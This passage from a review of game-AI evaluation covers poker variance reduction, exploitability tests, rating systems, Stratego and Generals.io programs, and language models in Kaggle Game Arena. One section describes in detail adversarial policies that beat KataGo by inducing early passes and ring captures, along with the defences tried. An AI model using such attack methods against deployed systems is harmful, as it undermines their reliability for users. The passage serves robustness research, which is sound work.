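In real poker some noise remains, because the value estimates are imperfect and nobody knows the human's policy. But the corrections average zero whatever the estimates are (in the example, ⅔ × (−⅔) + ⅓ × 4/3 = 0), so poor estimates leave more noise in the result without biasing it. In the million hands that Burch and colleagues analysed, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 13 big blinds to 4. At that level, about 25,000 hands would be enough to detect a 50 mbb edge, less than a tenth as many as without AIVAT. DeepStack's value networks gave better estimates, which narrowed the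 margin of error on its win over professionals as much as playing about thirty times as many hands would have.

This guarantee holds only if the testers choose the value estimates before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm (*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, 2026) deliberately broke this rule with the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played at tables with five professionals. When they tuned the estimates to make the results look as precise as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance in either case.

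Kim and Sandholm's figures show how much the original analysis of Pluribus depends on AIVAT, though they do not dispute that analysis. Pluribus lost 70 mbb per hand in actual chips, with a standard error of 88, but the AIVAT-adjusted result was a win of 48. The raw result is noisy enough to be compatible with the adjusted one, but only the adjusted result is evidence that Pluribus was better.

Giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates reduced the number of hands needed by 43% compared with an unweighted version of the method. However, the unweighted version was noisier than counting chips, so the reduction compared with chip counts is about 27%.

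### Opponents that know the policy

Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will break even on average against an equilibrium player, but will lose every game to anyone who notices the habit. Removing luck from the results against the equilibrium player would not reveal this weakness. Measuring exploitability, which is how much a player loses to the best possible counter-strategy, would reveal it, but no one can calculate exploitability for no-limit hold'em because the game is too large.

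Lisý and Bowling found a cheap way to get a partial answer. Their method, local best response, is a simple opponent that knows the program's policy but not its cards. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hand the program might hold. It then compares its own options by looking one action ahead and assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. When it has no bet to call, it values a bet of x chips at

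F × pot + (1 − F) × [W × (pot + x) − (1 − W) × x]

where F is the probability that the program folds and W is the chance of winning if it does not. In the bluffing game, player 1 with the queen has W = 0, a pot of 2 and a bet of 1. If player 2 calls with probability c, the bet is worth 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c. Local best response therefore bluffs when player 2 calls less than two-thirds of the time, which is exactly right.

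Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that relied on abstraction, and Moravčík and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on DeepStack.

| Policy tested | Most that local best response won, in mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean, 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean, 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot, 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1, 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |
| DeepStack | Nothing (it lost between 383 and 775) |

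Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). Against an opponent that exploited its weaknesses, each would have lost more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although it was the more exploitable of the two by this measure.

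Most of these losses came from merging different hands into one bucket. Local best response won its 4,020 mbb per hand from Slumbot using only calls, folds, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which programs of this kind nearly always include in their smaller game. A program that kept every hand separate had room for only a few bet sizes. It beat local best response by 536 mbb per hand when both used the same few bets, but lost by 2,403 when local best response could use other sizes.

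Local best response can greatly underestimate how exploitable a program is. With betting restricted to those few sizes, an exact best response would have won 90 mbb per hand against the same program, while local best response lost 536. Its weakness is that it goes all-in too early. Against someone who always calls, the best plan is to wait for all the public cards and then go all-in with the better half of one's hands. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and wins only 34. DeepStack's result is therefore good evidence that DeepStack lacks the gross flaws of earlier programs, but it does not set an upper limit on how exploitable DeepStack is.

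### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb that suits poker. In other games, researchers can train an attacker by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the program. One such method, ISMCTS-BR, combines learning with tree search, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as expensive. No attacker can win more than a best response does, so

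attacker's average payoff − attacker's payoff at equilibrium ≤ exploitability

A successful attack proves that the program has a weakness at least as large as the attacker's winning margin. If the attack fails, the attacker may only have needed more training or a better method.

Many researchers avoid this uncertainty by using games small enough for exact calculation. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses total exploitability, which it calls NashConv, to measure how far a learned pair of policies is from equilibrium. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) reports half that total, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same policies.

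Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the usual small games test the wrong skill. To succeed in them, a program needs nearly exact probabilities in a few recurring situations, while in a large game it must play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues also distrust head-to-head results in large games, and have made exact exploitability available for five games of intermediate size.

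The evaluation in *StratFormer* is careful but has no worst-case test. The program learns to exploit its opponents' habits in Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck. Caen and colleagues gave it and an equilibrium policy identical deals against 12 flawed opponents, and it won an average of 0.106 big blinds more per hand than the equilibrium policy. They tested its safety by playing it against the equilibrium policy, and it did 0.050 big blinds worse than that policy did against itself. But an equilibrium policy does not adapt to exploit mistakes, so this result is weak evidence of how much StratFormer would lose to an opponent that did. Their 95% intervals are also too narrow, because they multiply the standard error by 1.96, and with only three trials the multiplier should be about 4.3.

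### When one rating is not enough

Ratings reduce many results to one number per player. In the Elo system, which chess players use, the difference between two ratings gives a predicted win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Suppose A beats B in 90% of their games, and B beats C in 90% of theirs. Elo places A 382 points above B and B 382 points above C, and predicts that A will beat C 98.8% of the time. If C instead beats A 90% of the time, no set of ratings can fit all three results. With equal numbers of games, the best fit gives all three players the same rating and predicts an even match for every pair, when each pair actually splits its games 90 to 10. The ratings also depend on who else is playing. If several copies of B join the pool, A's rating rises and C's falls, although nobody has changed how they play.

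For this reason, Li, Schultz and colleagues avoided Elo in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), where they compared search algorithms across more than 400 games and other environments. One of their alternatives, AlphaRank, models a population that uses one policy until a policy that beats it takes over. It scores each policy by the share of time the population spends using it. A, B and C would each get a third, and a fourth policy that lost to all of them would get almost nothing. AlphaRank therefore doesn't invent an order within the cycle, but its scores still cover only the policies in the tournament, so they miss any weakness that none of those policies exploits.

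### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, had such a weakness. It is far stronger than any human professional under normal conditions, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacker could make only legal moves. During training, it had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's weights. It started from random play and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo, using only its own moves as training examples. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network rather than its own. Wang and colleagues trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved, and then against KataGo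 with deeper search.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

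The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs whom KataGo easily beats, a cycle that a single rating cannot represent.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used similar attacks against several other leading Go programs.

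KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that arise during the attack. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences, by training new attackers against each.

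| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| Training on known attack positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

In the nine-round defence, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker found a winning variation. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. The variations mostly differ in the shape of the ring or the stones inside it, and people find them about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned responses to particular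 shapes rather than the general idea that an opponent can capture a ring.

The third defence tested whether the original type of network caused the weakness. It did not, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never meet an opponent who builds such positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using methods that aim for equilibrium, but they did not test either. AlphaStar trained against exploiters for a similar purpose.

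A perfect Go player never needs to randomise, but KataGo shows that this is little help to a learning program that is far from perfect. Full information does not make a strong program hard to beat, and nobody has a guarantee for KataGo like the one for Cepheus, even though Cepheus has to deal with hidden cards.

### What a report of a game win should state

- Who the opponents were, how the testers chose them, and whether they specialise in the version of the game they played.
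- How many games they played, including any that someone abandoned.
- The margin of error, with the raw result beside any correction for luck, and confirmation that the testers fixed the correction in advance.
- The conditions, including changes to the rules, time limits, and what each side could see and do.
- What the human players stood to gain by playing well to the end.
- Whether opponents could study the program, play it repeatedly and change their approach.
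- The result of a worst-case test. If exact exploitability is out of reach, the report should describe the strongest attack anyone tried, what the attacker knew about the program, and how much computing it used.

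## Stratego and the return of simple policy gradients

KataGo kept a serious weakness through years of self-play, even though Go has no hidden information. In 2022, most researchers expected plain self-play to fail outright in games with hidden information, because a program that keeps adjusting to its own latest strategy can cycle through the same strategies forever. They therefore built more elaborate algorithms based on game theory. Over the next four years, several experiments showed that ordinary policy gradient methods do as well or better if they keep the policy random enough and update it in small enough steps.

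### Going round in circles

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins a point if the coins match, and player 2 wins a point if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Heads earns player 1 2(2y − 1) more than tails does, and earns player 2 2(2x − 1) less. A simple policy gradient method changes each probability in proportion to these differences, with a step size s:

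new x = x + s × 2(2y − 1)

new y = y − s × 2(2x − 1)

Suppose x starts at 0.6, y at 0.5, and s is 0.05. Player 2 shows tails more often to avoid matching, player 1 follows, player 2 switches to heads, and player 1 follows again. A full circle takes about 32 steps, and each step moves the pair 2% further from equilibrium, so the distance grows by 87% per circle. During the third circle, the probabilities start reaching 0 and 1, where an opponent who knows the policy wins every time.

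Regularization adds a pull towards a reference policy, which here is to show heads half the time. With a pull of strength α, the steps become

new x = x + s[2(2y − 1) − α(x − ½)]

new y = y − s[2(2x − 1) + α(y − ½)]

If α is 1 and the step size stays the same, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by 3% per step, so the policy spirals inward instead of circling. The latest policy now converges, whereas CFR guarantees convergence only for the average policy. It reaches the equilibrium here because the reference policy happens to be the equilibrium. In most games the two differ, and the pull toward the reference policy leaves the latest policy somewhere between them.

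### The specialised alternatives

Fictitious play repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies. Double oracle instead trains each best response against an equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far. In matching pennies, double oracle finishes once each player has found "always heads" and "always tails", because an even mixture of the two is the equilibrium. Both methods converge if the best responses are exact. But in a large game, each round requires a complete reinforcement learning run, and Perolat and colleagues point out that the number of policies needed may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

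Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are deep-learning versions of these two methods. PSRO also inspired AlphaStar's league.

Deep versions of CFR use neural networks to estimate regrets for situations too numerous to store. If such a program learns from single sampled games, it has to correct for how likely each line of play was. It must give a thousand times the weight to a line that comes up once in a thousand games, which makes the estimates very noisy in long games. A later method, ESCHER, avoids this correction but has to gather data by choosing actions uniformly at random. Rudolph and colleagues note that such play may not reach enough of the situations that matter.

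### DeepNash

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used a policy gradient method with regularization built into the reward. Perolat and colleagues call the algorithm regularised Nash dynamics. When a player chooses action a and the opponent chooses a′, the player receives

adjusted reward = reward − η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η log[π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′)]

Here π and π′ are the two players' policies, π_ref and π′_ref are their reference policies, and η sets the strength of the regularization. A player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent receives the payment, so the game remains zero-sum. While the reference policies stay fixed, learning settles at a point where

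π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(Q(a) / η)

and Q(a) is the action's average payoff. This point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game. The algorithm therefore makes the policies it has reached the new reference policies and starts again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using reference policies that show heads 99.9% of the time and η = 0.2. In the first round, player 1 settles on showing heads 89.6% of the time and player 2 on 26.3%. Applying the formula again gives 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%, then 50% and 50%. Moving the reference policy removes the error that a fixed one would leave.

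DeepNash learned to arrange its 40 pieces and to move them without using data from human games. It trained on about 5.5 billion games, 768 in each of 7.21 million training steps. Unlike the leading poker programs, it did not search during play. The network gave every legal move at least a small probability, so an opponent could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. The researchers fixed this by removing unlikely moves in a final phase of training and by adding checks for obvious mistakes during play.

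Some of DeepNash's games show it using hidden information in ways that precise control of units cannot explain. In one, DeepNash had lost two strong pieces, but its opponent had revealed many high-ranking pieces and DeepNash had revealed none of its remaining ones. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another, it chased a strong piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its highest-ranking piece. The opponent sent out its spy, the only piece that can capture the highest-ranking piece by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout. Perolat and colleagues chose these examples, so the examples do not show how often such bluffs worked.

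In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website. Its rating of 1,799 put it third for the year, behind players rated 1,868 and 1,831, and it also came third in the all-time ranking. Sokota and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it was one of the world's top three players. Most Stratego players had left Gravon by then, and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. Opponents also did not know that they were playing a program, or that its policy was fixed, which meant they could safely attack the same weakness again. DeepNash was very strong, but not as strong as the best humans. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, with losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

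### Magnetic mirror descent

A simpler regularised method, magnetic mirror descent, appeared in 2023. Its developers, including Sokota, found that it could compete with CFR in small games even though it was an ordinary self-play learner. At each decision, it chooses the new policy π that maximises

sum over actions of π(a)q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one policy differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

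- The sum is the average payoff, where q(a) is the estimated value of action a. On its own, it would put all the probability on the best action.
- α KL(π, ρ) is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet", which usually chooses all actions equally often. This is the regularization, and α is its strength.
- (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) is a penalty for moving away from the current policy πₜ. It limits the size of the update, and a larger η allows a bigger step.

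With two actions and an even-handed magnet, the update has a simple form. The log-odds of an action are the logarithm of its probability divided by the other action's probability, and

new log-odds = (old log-odds + η × difference in value) / (1 + αη)

In the bluffing game, suppose that player 1 bets the queen half the time and player 2 calls half the time, so betting the queen is worth half a chip more than checking. With η = 1 and α = 0.1, the bluffing rate rises from 50% to 61%. CFR, starting from the same point, jumped to 100%.

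In the same game, regularization moves the result away from equilibrium. If player 1 always bets the ace, magnetic mirror descent with α = 1 converges to a bluffing rate of 55%, well above the equilibrium rate of 33%, and an opponent could exploit the difference to gain 0.11 chips per hand. With α = 0.1, it converges to 37%, and the opponent could gain only 0.02 chips per hand. Stronger regularization makes learning more stable but the result less accurate, so it makes sense to start with a large α and reduce it.

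Rudolph and colleagues noticed that standard policy gradient methods already had all three parts of this update. PPO, which OpenAI used for Dota 2, raises the average payoff, usually includes a bonus for randomness, and limits the size of each step by clipping. If magnetic mirror descent worked in hidden-information games, PPO should work too.

### Seven thousand training runs

Checking this required games large enough to need a neural network but small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Two of them were phantom tic-tac-toe and dark Hex, in which players try to connect two opposite sides of a small board. Players in both games cannot see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" version of each game, where the player loses the turn. Those versions bring the total to four, and the fifth game was liar's dice, where players make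 increasingly bold claims about dice, some of which are hidden from them. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such research, ran out of memory when computing a best response in these games, while the new code takes under a minute.

Rudolph and colleagues compared three general policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and DeepNash's algorithm. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm, 350 in all, and ran every setting three times on each game. They then ran the best five settings for each algorithm and game ten more times each. The experiments took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

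The general methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and DeepNash's algorithm matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO usually did much worse, and ESCHER did much worse in every game. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking. Rudolph and colleagues show the trained programs' exploitability mainly in charts, but they give numbers for PSRO and for exact solvers that store the whole game without a neural network.

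| Game | Information sets | Average result for player 1 at equilibrium | Exploitability: discounted CFR, exact | Exploitability: fictitious play, exact | Exploitability: PSRO, best tenth of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.0004 | 0.102 | 0.79 or lower |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.0004 | 0.287 | 0.80 or lower |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | 0.72 or lower |
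| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.0010 | 0.193 | 0.75 or lower |
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The exact solvers ran for 512 iterations. In PSRO's column, an exploitability of 1 means that a perfect opponent would win every game, and at least half of PSRO's settings scored between 0.98 and 1. The study's main text halves the total exploitability, but the formula in its appendix does not. The exact solvers' figures may therefore be on a scale twice as large, which would not change the overall comparison.

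The table also limits the study's case against CFR. In a test run, magnetic mirror descent's approximate distance from equilibrium was about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. An exact solver gets hundreds of times closer in both games. CFR is still the better choice when a game fits in memory, and the study's criticism applies only to attempts to combine CFR with deep learning.

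Dark Hex is also a weak test of whether a learner can randomise. Player 1 can win every game with a fixed plan, which Rudolph and colleagues print in full, so a learner limited to fixed plans could find an equilibrium. PSRO found one in some runs.

Earlier papers may have made the general methods look weaker than they are, partly because of the settings they used. In this study, the best weight for the randomness bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2, while common software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults suit a single-player task, where a program can eventually settle on one action. Rudolph and colleagues also suspect that researchers made little effort to tune methods they expected to fail. In MIT EECS's article *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, Sokota said the field had not done the engineering needed for a rigorous comparison. The article covers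 the paper's presentation at an April 2026 conference.

The same objection can be made to the new study. The researchers, who included a developer of magnetic mirror descent, expected the specialised methods to lose. They started the general methods with a randomness bonus of 0.05, already known to suit such games, while NFSP's starting values came from a much smaller poker game. But every algorithm got the same number of trials, and ESCHER started from values its own developers had chosen for similar games. PSRO did no better when the researchers let it train each best response for up to twenty times as long.

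Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of their five games are similar, that all five have two players with opposed interests, and that they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, despite dozens of later variants. Each run lasted only 10 million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training. The study is strong evidence against dismissing PPO, but it does not show how these methods would rank in larger games.

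### Ataraxos

Ataraxos applied the same idea to full Stratego. One neural network arranges its pieces, and another chooses moves and predicts whether the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw. Both networks are small, with 12.6 million and 14.7 million parameters, compared with OpenAI Five's 159 million.

Its training depends on coordinating the strength of regularization with the size of the updates. Matching pennies shows why. The policies in that game spiral inwards only if

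s < 2α / (16 + α²)

With α = 1, any step size below about 0.118 works. With α = 0.1, the limit drops to 0.0125, so a step of 0.05, which is safe with α = 1, would send the policies outwards again. A program that weakens its regularization to become more accurate must therefore take smaller steps.

Over about 42,000 rounds of training, Sokota and colleagues' formulas lower the move network's regularization strength from 0.05 to 0.002 and its learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000005. Weakening the regularization too fast brought quick early gains, but the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. Weakening it too slowly left the program underdeveloped. DeepNash instead kept the strength fixed and dealt with the error from regularization by moving the reference policy.

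### Search as one more update

DeepNash played without search, but Ataraxos found a way to search without listing the opponent's possible arrangements. After self-play, Sokota and colleagues trained a third network to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from everything a player has seen. They could check its predictions in training because a simulator knows the answers. During a game, this belief network generates plausible arrangements, and Ataraxos tries each legal move against them. It plays 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, lets the move network choose for both sides, and averages the predicted results to get a value q(a) for each move. It then makes one more update of the kind used in training, for the current decision only:

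new probability of a is proportional to [exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β]^(1/(α + β))

Here π is the move network's policy and ρ is the reference policy. The constants are α = 0.002 and β = 0.02, where β corresponds to 1/η in magnetic mirror descent. If two moves start out equally likely under both policies and the search estimates one move's value as 0.02 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, that move's probability rises from 50% to 71%. A difference of 0.1 raises it to 99%.

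This avoids two problems with the simple search described in the section on no-limit hold'em. First, the move network receives only the information that a player in its seat would have, so players in the continuations cannot act on what is hidden from them. Second, Ataraxos does not simply pick the highest-valued move, because the values are calculated on the assumption that both sides play like the move network, and a large change of policy would make that assumption false.

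Sokota and colleagues tested how much these precautions matter.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2,095 |
| With the search used against people | 2,218 |
| Search with a belief based on random play | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for leaving the move network's policy (β = 0) | 1,733 |

Search adds 123 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 67% of games against the network alone. Without the penalty, the program is far weaker with search than without it, because search exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. The learned belief seems to help, although the 95% intervals for the two belief versions overlap slightly. Search can improve the policy only as much as a single update can, however much computing it uses.

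### Fifteen wins, one loss and four draws

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and knew that the program would not adapt. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

If two equal players had 16 decisive games, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely sequences of results. One of them gives all the wins to a particular player and 16 give that player exactly one loss, so the chance of at least 15 wins is

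17 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026

This calculation leaves out the draws and assumes the games were independent. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that they were not, because Niemeijer was studying the program and changing tactics between games. That should have helped Niemeijer, so it makes the result more impressive, although the exact probability is less reliable. At the world championship in August 2025, attendees played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

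These conditions were much tougher than DeepNash's on Gravon, and the evidence that Ataraxos is stronger than the best humans is convincing. It is less certain how hard the program is to beat, because twenty games give one person a limited chance to find a flaw, and Sokota and colleagues do not report training an attacker against it, the method researchers used to find KataGo's weakness.

Players noticed that Ataraxos often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and arranged its pieces less predictably than humans do. It also stalled when it was behind, so persistently that some people considered it rude.

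Ataraxos's self-play training used 16 graphics processors for a week, its belief network trained on four processors for four days, and the total cost was under $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took. Faster simulation explains only part of the difference, because Ataraxos also needed only 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepNash's code no longer works.

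### The same method in other games

Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces, so games are shorter and depend more on luck. Ataraxos played four series of 50 games. In the first three, it used its policy without search because the belief network was still training.

| Opponent | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
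| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first series against Niemeijer could easily be luck, as an equal player would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. The combined result is very unlikely to be luck. Niemeijer also lost the last series by a wider margin, despite having played 50 practice games against nearly the same program beforehand.

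In Hanabi, search raised the average two-player score from 24.45 to 24.65 out of 25. With five players, it raised the average from 23.49 to 24.41 and the share of perfect games from 27% to 58%. The program's scores are the best yet for all four team sizes. But all the players were copies of the program, so the scores are only weak evidence of how well it would play with people.

In dou dizhu, search raised the program's advantage over PerfectDou from 0.152 to 0.199 points per game. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants, but their figures do not really support this. Against the version without search, adding search improved the peasants' result by 0.120 points and the landlord's by 0.095. The difference between these gains is smaller than the standard error of either, which is nearly 0.04.

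### Generals.io

Generals.io is a simple real-time strategy game for two or more players. Each player builds an army on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and tries to capture the opponent's base, called a general. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has, so a player can guess whether the enemy is expanding or preparing an attack.

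Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play two-player Generals.io using PPO with a bonus for randomness. Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, it used no stored opponents, human games or shaped rewards. It played only its current self and received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The shorter match is weaker evidence, because a player of equal strength would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

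The program also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, where it won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. AlphaStar played far fewer games in its ladder trial. Speed probably helped the program less than it would in StarCraft, since each side can make only one move per half-second turn, but a program, unlike a person, can examine the whole board in that time.

An earlier version of the program shows how much computing power mattered. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a development account, reports that this version began by imitating 16,320 human games. Self-play then made it extremely aggressive, and people who knew how to defend could beat it. Its developers added shaped rewards and a pool of three earlier versions as opponents, which helped it reach the top 25. The new version dropped all of this, but it trained on 260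 billion steps, and its simulator runs on a graphics processor at nearly 5,000 times the old one's peak speed. Some of the earlier complications may have been substitutes for experience that the developers lacked the computing power to generate.

### What the general methods still get wrong

A randomness bonus does not guarantee that a program will find a good plan. On a full-size Generals.io map, two random players almost never capture a general, so there are hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues added some human help to plain self-play. They first placed the generals two to six cells apart, then widened the gap each time the program won at least 60% of its games against a random opponent. They also chose which facts about the past the network would receive, such as where it had seen the enemy general, instead of having it learn what to remember.

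Judging individual moves is also difficult. PPO estimates an action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected, and most of these estimates are close to zero and mostly noise. Ataraxos trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. Surprisingly, it also improved the final program, and Sokota and colleagues do not have an explanation for this. Straka and colleagues halved the time per round with a similar filter.

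The noise from later random choices that Fan and Farina identified also affects PPO's estimates. Their corrected method improved play in dou dizhu. It also reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with four other policy gradient methods in liar's dice and the two abrupt games, and used about 5% more computing. Their versions of the older methods also did better than those in Rudolph and colleagues' study, so that study had not shown the best performance these methods can reach.

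Fan and Farina also trained the corrected method on two-player no-limit hold'em for 63 hours with four graphics processors. Without search, it won 33 ± 19 mbb per hand over a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot, a poker program based on CFR. They do not consider this a decisive win, and if 19 is the standard error, as it is in their dou dizhu results, the margin is not statistically significant at the 95% level. Slumbot is also a limited test, since its 2016 version was highly exploitable. The result shows that a general learning method can now reach the level of a good poker program without search, but it does not show that the method is as hard to exploit as DeepStack or Libratus.

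## Language models as players of hidden-information games

The programs in the previous section each learned a game by playing it millions of times or more. Since at least 2023, researchers have also tried hidden-information games on general language models, which were not built for any particular game. The model reads a description of the situation and replies with a move. Tests in 2025 and 2026 used models like GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A win by Ataraxos over a Stratego champion is evidence for the method that trained it, whereas researchers hope to learn from a language model's success at poker how well the model itself reasons about opponents and uncertainty.

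In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, Silver argues that playing poker well would be better evidence of general intelligence in a language model than in a specialised program. When he asked OpenAI's o3 to simulate a hand between eight players, it got nearly everything wrong. Yet o3 won a five-day tournament between nine chatbots, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, and it came second in a much larger test, Kaggle Game Arena. Silver had o3 deal the cards and keep track of everyone's chips, whereas in Game Arena software does this and the model only chooses its actions.

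### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that models may have seen the answers to fixed test questions, and that such tests no longer distinguish between models once their scores approach 100%. A game, by contrast, gets harder as the opponents improve. Google also conceded that specialised programs such as the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model.

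Game Arena started with chess as a test of reasoning and planning. It added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 because real-world decisions, unlike chess moves, rarely rest on complete information (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

The poker test in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two-player no-limit hold'em. At each decision, the model receives a text record of the hand, in the format used by the website PokerStars, that shows the model's cards, the public cards, the chips and the betting so far. Instructions written with advice from professionals tell it to maximise its average winnings, to start from equilibrium play and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. The model must explain its reasoning and name an action without being given a list of legal ones. If it names an illegal action twice in a row, the software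 checks on its behalf, or folds if there is a bet to call.

The hands come in batches of 100. Both players start every hand with 100 big blinds, but they can read the record of all earlier hands in the batch, including the private cards of players who folded. Those cards stay hidden in ordinary poker, so seeing them should make an opponent's habits much easier to learn. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not report whether models won more in the last hands of a batch than in the first, so the results do not show how much the models adapted.

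The models played each batch twice, with the cards and seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. Each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models played 20,000 hands, or 900,000 in total. The poker results in the table are in mbb per hand, converted from the published figures in big blinds per 100 hands. The chess ratings are relative to the weakest model, which is set at zero. Only eight of the ten models played Werewolf.

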